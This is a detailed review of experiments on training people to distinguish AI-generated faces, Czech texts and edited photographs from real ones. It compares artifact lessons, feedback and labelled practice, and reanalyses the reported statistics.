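Gray and colleagues report a d′ of −0.07 for trained typical judges on single faces, but the minus sign appears to be a mistake. The hit and false-alarm rates imply a value slightly above zero, and the paper's statistical comparison with trained super-recognizers is consistent only with +0.07. Neither value differs reliably from guessing, so the conclusion is the same.

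Training raised the typical judges' hits by 20 points by removing a systematic error, the AI hyperrealism that Kramer and colleagues also found. But it left them guessing, so they called about half the faces of each kind synthetic. Super-recognizers started at the level of guessing and ended with about 64% accuracy.

Training also shifted the criterion. Untrained judges in both groups leaned towards answering "real", while trained judges leaned neither way. Added suspicion explains only part of the typical judges' improvement. They called just under 40% of all faces synthetic without training and 50% with it, and most of the additional "synthetic" answers were correct. If the untrained typical judges had only become suspicious enough to make as many false alarms as the trained ones, they would have caught about 34% of the fakes, compared with the 51% that trained judges caught. Trained super-recognizers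 caught more fakes than untrained ones while making slightly fewer false alarms, so suspicion explains none of their gain.

Training also improved scores on the paired task, where greater suspicion can't raise them, but the gains were smaller. Typical judges' d′ rose by 0.23, compared with 0.56 for single faces, and super-recognizers' d′ rose by 0.39, compared with 0.71. Everyone had practised on single faces, and Gray and colleagues take the improvement on pairs as evidence that the training works for different tasks. The smaller gains suggest that the training carried over only partly, though different people did the two tasks.

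Trained judges took longer over each face, probably because they were searching for flaws. Gray told Live Science that anyone checking a face should slow down and inspect its features. Slowing down without training doesn't seem to help much. Gray and colleagues also tested untrained volunteers with typical scores on face tests, who took 2.3 seconds per face and did no better than the paid judges who took 1.6. Among trained typical judges, slower people had a somewhat higher d′ on single faces (a correlation of 0.32), but the researchers found no reliable relation among trained super-recognizers or in either trained group on pairs.

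The gains on single faces were spread across many images rather than confined to a few with glaring flaws. Among typical judges, hits rose by more than ten points on 47 of the 80 synthetic faces and fell on nine. Among super-recognizers, they rose by that much on 55 and fell on three. But these counts partly reflect the judges' greater readiness to answer "synthetic". On pairs, typical judges improved by more than ten points on 30 of the synthetic faces and got worse on 28. Only 60 to 75 people in each group judged each image, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

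Gray and colleagues think their untrained participants did worse than those in earlier studies because StyleGAN3 makes more realistic faces than StyleGAN2. The choice of images may matter more. Before any lesson, Chen and colleagues' participants caught about 68% of StyleGAN3 faces, more than twice the share that Gray's typical judges caught. They did much worse on StyleGAN2 faces. Chen's team had rejected StyleGAN3 images with flaws that were obvious at a glance, but ignored details such as teeth, pupils and hair. Nightingale and Farid had already selected the StyleGAN2 images that Chen's team used.

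Gray and colleagues expect lessons like theirs to become less effective as generators leave fewer artifacts. They point to two earlier experiments on morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same document. In one, the images had blurred hair and jawlines, and people got better at spotting the morphs after learning to look for these flaws. In the other, the researchers removed the flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as unusually smooth skin, but the training had no detectable effect.

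### What super-recognizers may be noticing

Gray and colleagues reasoned beforehand that their lesson could help explain any advantage super-recognizers had. If super-recognizers were already good at spotting artifacts, a lesson on artifacts should help them less than it helps other people, but if they relied on something else, it should help them at least as much.

Super-recognizers gained as much as typical judges. Their d′ on single faces rose by 0.71, compared with 0.56, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). The researchers conclude that super-recognizers use signs unrelated to artifacts, and that the lesson gives them additional signs. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which super-recognizers relied less than other people on how familiar or memorable a face seemed.

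The similar gains are fair evidence that super-recognizers weren't already skilled at spotting artifacts, but weaker evidence that they had other useful signs to go on. Untrained super-recognizers could not tell real from synthetic when shown single faces. They did better than typical judges because they avoided the error that put those judges below chance. They could have done this by ignoring a misleading impression, such as familiarity, without noticing anything that distinguishes a fake. Their score on pairs was slightly positive, but it was not reliably above chance either.

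Super-recognizers' advantage after training also has more than one possible explanation. They do well on some visual tasks that don't involve faces, so they may have been better at finding the artifacts they had just learned about. They were also unpaid volunteers, while the trained typical judges were paid. In the untrained groups, typical volunteers did no better than paid participants, which suggests that motivation mattered little there. But Gray and colleagues did not train any typical volunteers, so they could not make the same comparison after the lesson. A test with artifact-free faces would show more directly whether super-recognizers use other signs.

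### A longer lesson without feedback

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) tested people before and after a more detailed lesson. The 184 participants judged 16 faces, were randomly assigned to either the lesson or an optional five-minute coffee break, and then judged another 16 faces. Each set contained eight real faces, four synthetic faces from a service based on StyleGAN2, and four from a diffusion model.

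The lesson taught people to check a face one region at a time, starting with the ears, then the eyes, the lower face, the forehead and face shape, and finally the hair. The researchers borrowed this method from a course that had improved people's ability to match photographs of strangers. The lesson then covered five kinds of flaw: odd skin texture, asymmetry, badly placed or distorted features, faulty accessories or makeup, and strange objects or distortions in the image. Participants saw examples with the flaws marked and explained, first one flaw at a time and then several in the same image.

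This training did not tell participants whether each answer was right. They learned their score only after the last of the 32 faces.

| | Lesson, before → after | Break, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all faces | 67.4% → 71.1% | 68.1% → 68.3% |
| Real faces recognized | 78% → 63% | 79% → 78% |
| StyleGAN2 faces caught | 25% → 63% | 25% → 24% |
| Diffusion faces caught | 89% → 95% | 90% → 93% |

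People who had the lesson improved by 3.7 points and ended up 2.8 points ahead of the control group, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Comparing the two groups' improvements gives a slightly larger effect of 3.5 points. The published tests imply that the 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from just below zero to about seven points.

This small overall effect combines a large gain on synthetic faces with a large loss on real ones. After the lesson, people caught 79% of all the synthetic faces, up from 57%, but mistook 37% of the real faces for synthetic, up from 22%. The control group hardly changed on either kind of face. Since both groups saw the same images, a difference in difficulty between the two sets can't explain the result.

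People seem to have learned something about StyleGAN2 faces. Their d′, calculated from group averages, rose from about 0.10 before the lesson to 0.67 after it. For diffusion faces it was 1.98 both times, so the few extra hits came from greater suspicion. Participants had little room to improve on those faces anyway. Each half had only four images of each type, so Rehman and colleagues are right to hesitate to draw conclusions about particular generators. They also used a single diffusion service, in 2024. Its results tell us little about newer systems, since ChatGPT faces fooled most people in the Kramer study a year later.

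Rehman's team recruited participants through social media, student and professional groups, a Danish university campus and the newsletter of a European biometrics association, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Some may have known more about synthetic faces than Gray's paid judges, which would help explain their higher starting score.

### Separating the lesson from the feedback

False alarms rose by 15 points after Rehman's lesson, which had no feedback, but barely changed after Gray's, which had ten rounds of feedback. Chen and colleagues suggest that feedback also kept Nightingale and Farid's trained judges from becoming too suspicious, because it showed them which faces were real.

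But these experiments used different faces, lessons and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. Gray's typical judges also called 46% of real faces synthetic before any training, twice the rate of Rehman's participants. The repeat of Geissler's experiment that used illustrated hints produced no rise in false alarms, although those hints came without feedback.

Some evidence suggests that feedback can help without a lesson. *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring, 2020) randomly assigned 496 people to judge 18 faces with or without feedback. The group with feedback caught 71% of the synthetic faces, compared with 60% in the other group, and both groups recognized 75% of the real ones. The synthetic faces came from the first version of StyleGAN.

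In both Nightingale and Farid's experiment and Gray's, the trained group had an artifact lesson and feedback, and the comparison group had neither, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from feedback. Chen and colleagues still credit the ten-point difference in Nightingale and Farid's results to the lesson. Accuracy stayed level over the session, which gives some support to that view, but the same pattern would appear if feedback had its full effect within the first dozen trials.

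Nightingale and Farid's trained judges also received feedback throughout the test, so their 59% accuracy doesn't show how well they would have done after the feedback stopped. Gray's participants got no feedback during the test, but they saw the artifact examples again after their ten practice faces, which mixed the lesson and the practice even more closely.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups: no training, the lesson, the feedback, or both. Everyone would then judge the same faces without feedback. If the group that got both did better than each group that got only one, the combination would be worth the extra effort. Gray's training is so short that the experiment would be fairly cheap to run, except for recruiting enough super-recognizers.

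Gray and colleagues also compared separate groups instead of testing the same people before and after training. Meike Ramon, a face-processing researcher who reviewed the paper before publication, wrote that this makes it uncertain how much the training improves an individual's skill. She also objected that nobody had retested the participants later, though the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a different short programme that still had an effect after 20 days.

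Comparing separate groups can give a good estimate of the average effect if people are assigned to training at random, but it can't show whether most people improved a little or a few improved a lot. Gray's team recruited new people for the trained groups instead of dividing one pool at random, so the groups may also have differed from the start. The trained super-recognizers scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some of the face tests, so greater talent is unlikely to explain their better results.

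Attention may also have differed between the groups. In the single-face task, the researchers excluded 27 of 90 untrained super-recognizers for failing attention checks, but only 7 of 83 trained ones. If these exclusions had any effect, they should have raised the untrained group's average and made the training look less useful than it was. Rehman's design avoids most of these problems by combining random assignment with tests before and after the lesson, but 16 faces per test are too few to measure an individual's progress very precisely.

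## Experiments in which feedback is the main teacher

Some researchers have left out the lesson and only told judges whether each answer was right, which is close to the popular account of how chick sexers learn. This also isolates the effect of feedback. In the face experiments by Gray and by Nightingale and Farid, the trained groups received a lesson and feedback together, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

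### Czech passages without hints

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn to tell Czech texts written by humans from those generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. The 254 participants were native speakers, mostly young and university-educated, and nobody told them what to look for.

The human writing came from Koditex, a collection of Czech texts ranging from fiction and blogs to transcribed speech. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text and asked it to continue in the same style. They then took an excerpt of about 100 words from GPT-4o's continuation and another of about the same length from the real one. Because both excerpts in a pair came from continuations of the same opening, they were hard to tell apart by topic.

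Each participant judged 17 pairs of passages, plus three more that only checked attention. For every pair, they said which passage was easier to read, chose the one they thought a human had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. After each answer, one group learned whether it was right and saw a label above each passage showing who had written it. The other group learned only its overall results, at the end.

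People who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% for people who didn't (52.0% to 58.7%). These scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without, using the formula for pairs. A greater tendency to suspect that text is machine-written can't explain the difference, because every pair contained exactly one machine-written passage.

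The average probably understates what people had learned by the end, since it includes their first guesses. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3 over 17 trials. A group that averaged 65% would then have started near 55%, like the people without feedback, and finished near 74%, a d′ of about 0.9. These endpoints are rough because the model assumes steady improvement, while the actual scores jumped up and down between trials. Without feedback, the odds fell by about 1% per trial, which is not reliably different from no change.

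People answered each pair before they saw feedback on it, and the next pair was different, so they could not have improved by remembering answers. But the group got feedback until the end of the experiment, so nobody tested how well they did without it.

### How much of the gain came from dropping a bad rule

Participants found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. They also tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one, which was wrong most of the time.

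In the group without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher when the human passage was the easier one to read. With feedback, they were 3.4 times higher. Combined with each group's overall score, these ratios give a rough picture of where people improved:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Human passage seemed easier (about 30% of pairs) | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-4o's passage seemed easier (about 70% of pairs) | 43% | 58% |
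| All pairs | 55% | 65% |

Nearly all of the improvement was on pairs where the rule gave the wrong answer. The same figures imply that people chose the easier passage as the human one about 66% of the time without feedback and about 54% with it. Feedback had almost eliminated the rule's effect on their choices.

The judges must also have been picking up on something useful, which the bad rule had partly hidden, because a judge who drops the rule and has nothing else to go on will score 50%. In the researchers' model, people would have scored about 61% if feedback had only reduced their reliance on readability and left the rest of their judgement as it was in the other group. By this estimate, a little over half of the ten-point gain came from trusting readability less.

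The remaining four points or so could come from a new skill or from dropping other bad rules that the researchers did not measure. Milička and colleagues deliberately let people find their own signs, "whether at a conscious or unconscious level", and did not ask them to explain their choices. The experiment therefore can't show whether the learners acquired the kind of wordless expertise attributed to chick sexers.

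A judge who reversed the rule, and always chose the harder-to-read passage as the human one, would have scored about 70%, which is above the feedback group's average and not far below its estimated score at the end. One sentence of instruction might therefore have taught people as much as 17 rounds of feedback. But somebody would first have had to discover that the human passages tended to be harder to read, and the feedback group improved without anyone knowing this in advance.

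The procedure may have made participants rely on the bad rule more than they normally would. Just before guessing the author, they had to say which passage was easier to read, and that question could have suggested readability as a clue. Both groups answered it, so the comparison between them is still fair, but readers who are never asked such a question may have less to unlearn.

### Beliefs about style and grammar

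Milička and colleagues also think that feedback corrected people's beliefs about style. They scored every passage on eight dimensions that linguists use to describe Czech, such as how static or dynamic a text is and whether it seems prepared or spontaneous. People without feedback did better when GPT-4o's passage was more static, more prepared, more cohesive or wider-ranging in its themes than the human one, apparently because they expected machines to write like administrators or scientists. None of these four dimensions had a significant effect in the feedback group.

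This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two groups hardly differ. For prepared versus spontaneous style, for example, the estimates were −0.33 without feedback and −0.28 with it. A direct comparison of the published estimates shows no reliable difference between the groups on any of the four dimensions. The difference for readability does hold up in the same comparison (p ≈ 0.02).

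Feedback may also have corrected false beliefs about AI's grammar. Before the experiment, participants rated how strongly they agreed that AI produces grammatically correct text, which was largely true of these passages. Those who agreed more strongly were more accurate if they received no feedback, but this prior belief made no difference among people who received feedback, perhaps because those who were wrong soon found out. But the questionnaire included nine statements about AI, so the pattern for this one could be a coincidence.

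Other Czech readers have shown a similar prejudice about quality. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025), people judged poems and guessed who wrote them, and their guesses were correct 45.8% of the time. They gave lower ratings to poems they believed were AI-generated, but on average they rated the AI poems at least as highly as the human ones. People who expect machine writing to be worse will make systematic mistakes once it is as good as human writing or easier to read.

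### Feedback and overconfidence

Milička's participants rated their confidence after every choice, and those who got no feedback did not know which of their answers to trust. Their odds of being right fell by about 13% with each extra point of confidence, and they were right less than half the time when they gave the highest rating. A few people in this group were wrong on most pairs, presumably because they stuck to a bad rule.

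With feedback, the odds of being right rose by about 9% with each point of confidence. This rise was not quite significant by itself (p = 0.09), so the evidence that feedback produced good calibration is modest. There is stronger evidence that feedback removed the harmful pattern, because the difference between the two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). Among the most confident answers, those from the feedback group were far more accurate.

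Feedback seems to have changed which answers people felt sure about, but average confidence was nearly the same in both groups (4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without). The short lessons that Clark and colleagues gave had a less useful effect, because they raised confidence more than accuracy. Even a judge who is right only 65% of the time gets some value from better calibration, because they can accept their confident answers and get a second opinion on the rest.

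Experience with AI did not help as feedback did. In both groups, people who often used language models were no more accurate than people who rarely did. In ordinary use, people seldom find out that they mistook machine text for human text, or the reverse.

### An experiment in which feedback made no difference

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) had already reported no benefit from feedback when people judged text. In one experiment, 1,000 Americans each judged 12 short self-descriptions in the style of profiles on a website for freelance workers. Half were real, and half came from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained further on 37,450 real profiles. Half of the participants learned after every answer whether it was correct.

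The group with feedback was right 51.2% of the time, no better than the group without it. With about 6,000 answers in each group, a gain of even three percentage points would probably have shown up. In a similar experiment with dating profiles, half of the participants could earn a $3 bonus for getting at least nine of 12 right, but they did no better than the rest.

Jakesch's participants had many false beliefs to correct. They were more likely to call a profile AI-generated if it contained grammatical mistakes, long words or unusual word combinations, although all of these were more common in human profiles. They also took first-person language and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but neither was related to who had written the profile. Because participants shared these beliefs, the researchers could predict their answers and exploit them. When the researchers used software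 to select the AI profiles that best fitted people's expectations, participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles humans had written.

Feedback may have failed here because the profiles had so few reliable signs to replace the false ones. The most useful sign was repetition. A separate group of readers, who did not have to guess the source, marked 12.7% of the AI profiles and 7.1% of the human ones as repetitive. Someone who judged six profiles of each kind would therefore have seen about one repetitive profile, and had little chance of learning that repetition suggested AI. A simple rule that classified a profile as AI-generated if a reader had marked it as repetitive or nonsensical was right only 58.8% of the time.

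The Czech experiment offered better conditions for learning. Its judges could compare the readability of two passages in every trial, and the difference went in the same direction in about 70% of trials. Judges of single profiles had to remember what earlier profiles were like. The machine-written profiles came from a GPT-3 model trained further to imitate one narrow kind of writing, while the machine-written Czech passages came from GPT-4o, which was only told to continue in the same style. Any of these differences could explain why the Czech judges learned and the profile judges did not, and no experiment has varied them separately.

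### Playing for course credit

Dugan and colleagues, whose players had to find the sentence where a text turned from human to machine writing, were among the first to examine learning over many rounds. Most of the machine writing came from GPT-2. Their players were students in two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence, and the terms were different in each:

| | First section | Second section |
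|---|---|---|
| Players | 141 | 102 |
| Extra course credit | Fixed, for 30 minutes of play | Dependent on points scored |
| Instructions | Basic rules | Rules and a detailed guide to spotting machine text |
| Average rounds played | 46 | 148 |
| Average points per round | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| Correlation between score and rounds played | −0.06 | 0.42 |

After every round, both sections saw who had written each sentence, but only the second improved. So feedback alone was not enough, even with more than twice as many rounds as Milička's participants had. Students who received the same credit whatever they scored had little reason to study the answers.

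The improvement in the second section is hard to attribute to any one cause, because these students had a reward for accuracy, a guide and about three times as much practice. The guide listed common errors and gave annotated examples, so it was a form of cue training. In a survey afterwards, whether a student had read the guide predicted their score better than any other answer, though keen students may be more likely to read guides. Students could also choose how long to play. If the weaker students stopped earlier, scores in the later rounds would have risen even if no individual had improved.

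Dugan's players may also have had fewer false beliefs to unlearn. Their three most common reasons for calling a sentence machine-written were also the most reliable: it was irrelevant, contradicted an earlier sentence or defied common sense. Bad grammar, which also misled Jakesch's participants, was the least reliable reason. GPT-2 made many errors of meaning that a careful reader could notice, so people who expected machine writing to be clumsy were closer to the truth than they would be now.

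Some students responded sensibly to their scores but learned how the game awarded points instead of how to spot machine-generated text. The scoring rule favoured late guesses over early ones, and these students noticed that they could earn points without reading by always giving the same late answer. The researchers removed every run of five or more identical answers, which affected 61 of the 241 players in the final count.

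### Newer text generators

Nobody seems to have repeated Milička's comparison using text from a 2026 model. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and its smooth Czech may not be typical of later systems. Feedback could still help people recognize a newer model's text, as long as that text differs from human writing in a way readers can notice often enough to learn.

The 2026 text studies that recorded changes over time provide little evidence about feedback. *TURING* found a tiny learning effect among 214 people, who judged about 43 texts each and were about 59% accurate overall.

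Loth and colleagues report more learning than that. In their experiment, which as they describe it involved no feedback, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements and fell after about 30, a drop they attribute to fatigue. But about 98% of their texts were machine-written, so accuracy would rise if people became readier to answer "machine", even if they got no better at telling human and machine text apart. The published numbers also conflict. The paper states that each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgements, but it reports only 2,318. The result is weak evidence of learning, though fatigue may well limit how much practice people can benefit from in one sitting.

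### Feedback on edited photographs

Feedback has had a larger effect in experiments with edited photographs. *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (2019) describes an online experiment in which more than 15,000 people saw pairs of images and guessed which one a neural network had altered by removing an object. After each guess, they found out whether they were right. The researchers randomized the order of the images to separate learning from differences in difficulty, and found that people improved with experience. But everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't show how much people would have learned from practice alone.

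In *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 268 participants to judge 32 images each, half of them altered. The images came from an online forum where people alter photographs for fun. One group received no feedback, a second learned when an answer was wrong, and a third received the same feedback together with a short lesson on the type of alteration they had just seen.

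The group without feedback got 18.0 of the 32 images right on average, the feedback group 22.1, and the group that also had lessons 22.3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each type of image. The figures for unaltered photographs and the d′ values are calculated from the published averages.

| | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback and lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed objects | 40% | 62% | 57% |
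| Parts copied within the photograph | 57% | 69% | 70% |
| Parts of several photographs combined | 62% | 75% | 78% |
| Touch-ups, such as smoothing or colour changes | 65% | 67% | 74% |
| Unaltered photographs | 57% | 70% | 69% |
| d′ | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Feedback improved accuracy on altered and unaltered photographs by about the same amount. The criterion stayed close to zero in all three groups, so the participants had not simply become more suspicious. Many of the lessons on artifacts in faces instead increased both hits and false alarms.

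The lessons added almost nothing to the overall score. Based on the spread of scores in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the lessons' extra effect runs from about two percentage points worse to three better. The lessons may have helped with touch-ups, where feedback alone brought no significant improvement, but people who had them did slightly worse on removed objects. Hoq and colleagues suggest that the lessons were too brief and simple. People also saw a lesson only after making a mistake, and those in the third group made about ten mistakes each, so they got little teaching.

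The feedback worked quickly. In an exploratory analysis of the first four images, the two groups with feedback already had an advantage of about 13 percentage points, as large as their advantage over the whole session. Participants judged the first image before receiving any feedback, so the gain must have appeared after at most three rounds of it. Three rounds seem too few to learn the signs of four types of editing. Participants may instead have looked more carefully once they knew the program would point out their mistakes, or they may have quickly realized how subtle an alteration could be.

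Looking more carefully would not necessarily take longer. Across the experiment, people were less accurate when they spent longer on an image, although Hoq and colleagues point out that difficult images may take more time.

These results may not apply to fully generated images. Most of an edited photograph is genuine, so a judge can look for a part that does not match the rest, such as a repeated pattern or a shadow without an object, but a fully generated image has no genuine part to compare with. Feedback on such images has had mixed results. It helped in the face experiment by Hulzebosch and colleagues but made no significant difference in Geissler's.

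The timing of the feedback may explain some of this. Hoq's and Hulzebosch's participants received it throughout the test, while Geissler's stopped receiving it when the test began. If feedback mainly keeps people alert, its benefit should disappear soon after it stops. Milička's participants also had feedback until the end, but greater alertness alone would not explain why their scores kept rising or why they came to rely less on one mistaken rule.

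## Labelled practice with faces, without a stated rule

Feedback helped Milička's Czech readers largely because it weakened their mistaken assumption that the more readable passage must be the human one. People make a similar mistake with faces. A research group that had identified which impressions mislead people later built a training session around those impressions. In the session, people study labelled faces and have to find the rule for themselves.

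### Synthetic faces that look more human than real ones

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's data, in which untrained people had judged StyleGAN2 faces and real portraits with about 48% accuracy, by the race of the face. Participants had called 69.5% of the White synthetic faces human, but only 52.2% of the White real ones. For all other faces, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%. The overall score therefore averaged accuracy of about 41% on the White faces, a quarter of the set, with near-chance accuracy on the rest.

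The researchers then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, all White Americans. Each judged 50 synthetic and 50 real faces. They judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces and 51.1% of the real faces to be human, which gave an average d′ of −0.49. The three faces most often judged human were all synthetic, and 93% of viewers judged the most convincing one to be human.

Miller and colleagues explain this with face-space theory, an influential account of face perception that treats each face as a point in an imaginary space, with the average face at the centre. Most faces lie fairly close to the centre, and unusual ones lie further out. Faces near the centre tend to look familiar and attractive but are hard to remember because so many others resemble them. A generator trained on thousands of portraits reproduces their most common features best, so its faces should fall even closer to the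 centre than real faces.

The same argument could explain why the effect appeared only for White faces. About 69% of the portraits used to train StyleGAN2 showed White people, so the generator had more examples from which to learn a typical White face. This part of the explanation is less certain, because the later experiment that measured how average the faces looked used only White faces.

The effect also occurs with other generators. Kramer's participants judged ChatGPT's faces to be real photographs more often than they judged actual photographs to be real. University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes a study that found the same bias, more strongly in older adults. The study also linked the bias to lower activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that helps people notice information that may call for caution. That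 link can't show whether the lower activity causes the mistake or results from it.

### Impressions that people read the wrong way

Scores reliably below chance mean that people see a difference between synthetic and real faces but draw the wrong conclusion from it. To find out which differences misled people, Miller and colleagues asked 610 others to rate the same faces, without telling them that some were synthetic. Each person rated the faces on one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry or memorability, using a scale from 0 to 100.

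The group then tested whether each attribute differed between synthetic and real faces, and whether it affected how often the earlier participants had called a face human. An attribute misleads people when more of it indicates one kind of face but leads them to guess the other. The table shows the results for the six attributes the group later used for training.

| Attribute | Synthetic faces, compared with real ones | How untrained judges used it |
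|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Higher | Wrong way round |
| Memorability | Lower | Wrong way round |
| Symmetry | Higher | Right way round |
| Attractiveness | Higher | Right way round |
| Distinctiveness | Lower | Hardly at all |
| Expressiveness | Lower | Hardly at all |

Synthetic faces also looked more familiar than real ones, but people took familiarity as a sign of a real person. Proportionality misled people most, accounting for about 70% of the combined effect of the three misleading attributes. That effect was nearly twice the combined effect of the attributes people used correctly, which were symmetry, attractiveness and consistent lighting.

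Amy Dawel, a co-author who led the training study, later gave a slightly different account in the Australian National University announcement, saying that untrained people often take symmetry, attractiveness and proportion as signs that a face is human. The two accounts may be compatible, because the 2023 analysis estimated the effect of each attribute with the other 13 held constant, and symmetrical faces presumably tend to be well proportioned too. People could therefore call symmetrical faces human more often overall, even if symmetry by itself makes them less likely to do so.

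Whether smooth skin is a useful cue depends on the images. Judges in the 2023 study tended to call smooth-skinned faces synthetic, and smoothness was one of the strongest influences on their answers, but the synthetic faces in that set were not reliably smoother than the real ones. Sulimani and colleagues report that most of their participants, who scored 65%, relied on skin and surface texture, and suggest that this may be why they did better than Miller's participants.

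The ratings contained far more information than the judges had used. A computer program that received only the average ratings on the 14 attributes sorted the faces with 94% accuracy. This shows that ordinary people, as a group, could see what separated the two kinds of face. It doesn't mean that one person could sort them as accurately, because each face had ratings from about 300 people, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual impressions.

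Participants who felt surer about the synthetic faces made more mistakes on them (a correlation of 0.39), and about half of the sample had a d′ below zero and were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Miller and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overestimate themselves. A simpler explanation is that people who read a sign backwards feel most certain when the sign is strongest, which is also when it misleads them most. If so, teaching people to read the signs correctly should improve both their accuracy and their confidence judgements.

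### An hour with a hundred labelled faces

*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could learn to read these impressions correctly. The researchers also described the study for general readers in *People can learn to spot AI faces* (Dawel, Mah and colleagues).

The main experiment had 45 participants, who came to a laboratory in Canberra. It had three stages:

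1. Participants took a test in which they tried to tell synthetic faces from real ones.
2. They rated about 100 other faces on the six attributes in the table above. The researchers told them which faces were synthetic and which were real, but did not tell them how any of the attributes differed between the two.
3. They took another test, with faces that had not appeared in the training.

The training took about an hour. If each participant rated every face on all six attributes, they made about 600 ratings each, or one every six seconds.

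In one of the tests, participants saw two real faces and one synthetic face, and had to pick the synthetic one. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The average was 40% before the training and 80% after it. All 45 participants improved, and several came close to 100%.

Every trial contained exactly one fake, so greater suspicion can't explain the gain. By the usual calculation for choices among three items, 40% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2 and 80% to about 1.65. These values are approximate because they come from group averages, but the gain of roughly 1.4 is about twice the largest gain in Gray and colleagues' experiment, which was 0.71 among super-recognizers.

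It also matters that every participant improved. Test scores vary by chance, so after a weak lesson we would expect some people to do worse the second time. Here the same people took a test before and after, and the gain was clearly general. Gray compared separate groups, which could not show how widely the gain was shared.

Participants' confidence changed as predicted. It matched their accuracy only after the training, and they also became faster and more confident when they were right.

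The Canberra participants' starting score is slightly puzzling. It was above 33%, but people who consistently read the signs backwards should score below that. Gray's untrained typical judges, who also saw StyleGAN3 faces, scored below chance even on pairs. The choice of images or participants could explain the difference. The Canberra participants started near chance and reached 80%, so they acquired a new skill, whereas Gray's typical judges mostly corrected a systematic error.

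### The control study and the repeats

Dawel and colleagues ran a separate control study in which people were tested twice, to check whether people might do better on the second test simply because they had already taken it. They concluded that practice with the test did not explain the gain. Pavão's results for repeated sessions suggest the same.

The trained group may have tried harder after spending an hour on a task with a researcher than the control group, which only took the test again. Extra effort probably didn't add 40 points, though, since motivation seemed to matter little among Gray's untrained participants. A stricter control group would spend the same hour rating the same faces without being told which were synthetic, which would match the trained group's effort and attention to the six attributes.

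Jim Tanaka and Eric Mah, psychologists at the University of Victoria in Canada who co-wrote the study, repeated the training with Canadian participants. Mah said that the new group improved "just as much". In *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, MacLaurin quotes Tanaka as saying that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour. That seems smaller than a rise from 40% to 80%, whether he meant percentage points or a proportional increase, but he may have been describing a different test, since the three-face task was only one of those used. The Canadian result still supports the finding, but the repeat was not fully independent because the same team designed the training and ran both studies.

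Dawel and colleagues also report that the training was just as effective online. This matters for cost and makes it less likely that the gain depended on having a researcher in the room.

### Why it worked better than lessons on artifacts

Dawel and colleagues call training on artifacts "largely ineffective", which is a little harsh. Gray's five-minute lesson raised typical judges' hits by 20 points, and Nightingale and Farid's trained group scored almost 11 points higher than the untrained group. But none of the artifact lessons came near a gain of 40 points. The table compares the new training with two lessons of known length.

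| | Time | Images shown with their true origin | What people learned to look at | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, typical judges | 5 minutes | 16 faces | Artifacts, such as a misplaced tooth | 0.56 on single faces, 0.23 on pairs |
| Kamali and colleagues | 30 minutes | 57 images of many kinds | Five categories of error | 0.36 |
| Dawel and colleagues | About an hour | About 100 faces | Six overall impressions | About 1.4 on sets of three |

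The researchers attribute the result to the kind of sign people learned to use. An artifact helps only with the faces that have it, but a slight shift towards the average affects nearly every face a generator makes, so a judge who has learned to notice the shift can use it on nearly all of them. *Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, provides some support for this. It found that synthetic faces were more average than real ones and that super-recognizers, who were better than other people at spotting synthetic faces, used the difference. Gray's team suspected that super-recognizers used a sign unrelated to artifacts, and averageness could be that sign.

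Training time and the number of examples could also explain much of the difference. Dawel's participants trained for about 12 times as long as Gray's and saw about six times as many labelled faces. Their training also included real faces throughout, while many artifact lessons showed only fakes. The fairest comparison would be an hour of artifact training with a hundred labelled faces, which nobody seems to have tried.

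A small amount of labelled practice, without guidance on what to look at, has done little to help people spot synthetic faces. Bray's participants who looked at 20 labelled synthetic faces were hardly better at telling fakes from real faces than the control group. But they saw a fifth as many faces as Dawel's participants, and none of those faces were real, so it is hard to say whether practice helped so little because of the lack of guidance, the small number of examples or the lack of real faces for comparison.

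### Whether the participants learned an intuition

Tanaka compares the result to "other forms of perceptual expertise", and the training resembles the popular account of chick sexing in some ways. Dawel's participants learned from examples, and nobody explained the rule to them. They also got faster as they improved, as people tend to do when they recognize something at a glance. By contrast, Gray's artifact lesson had slowed people down.

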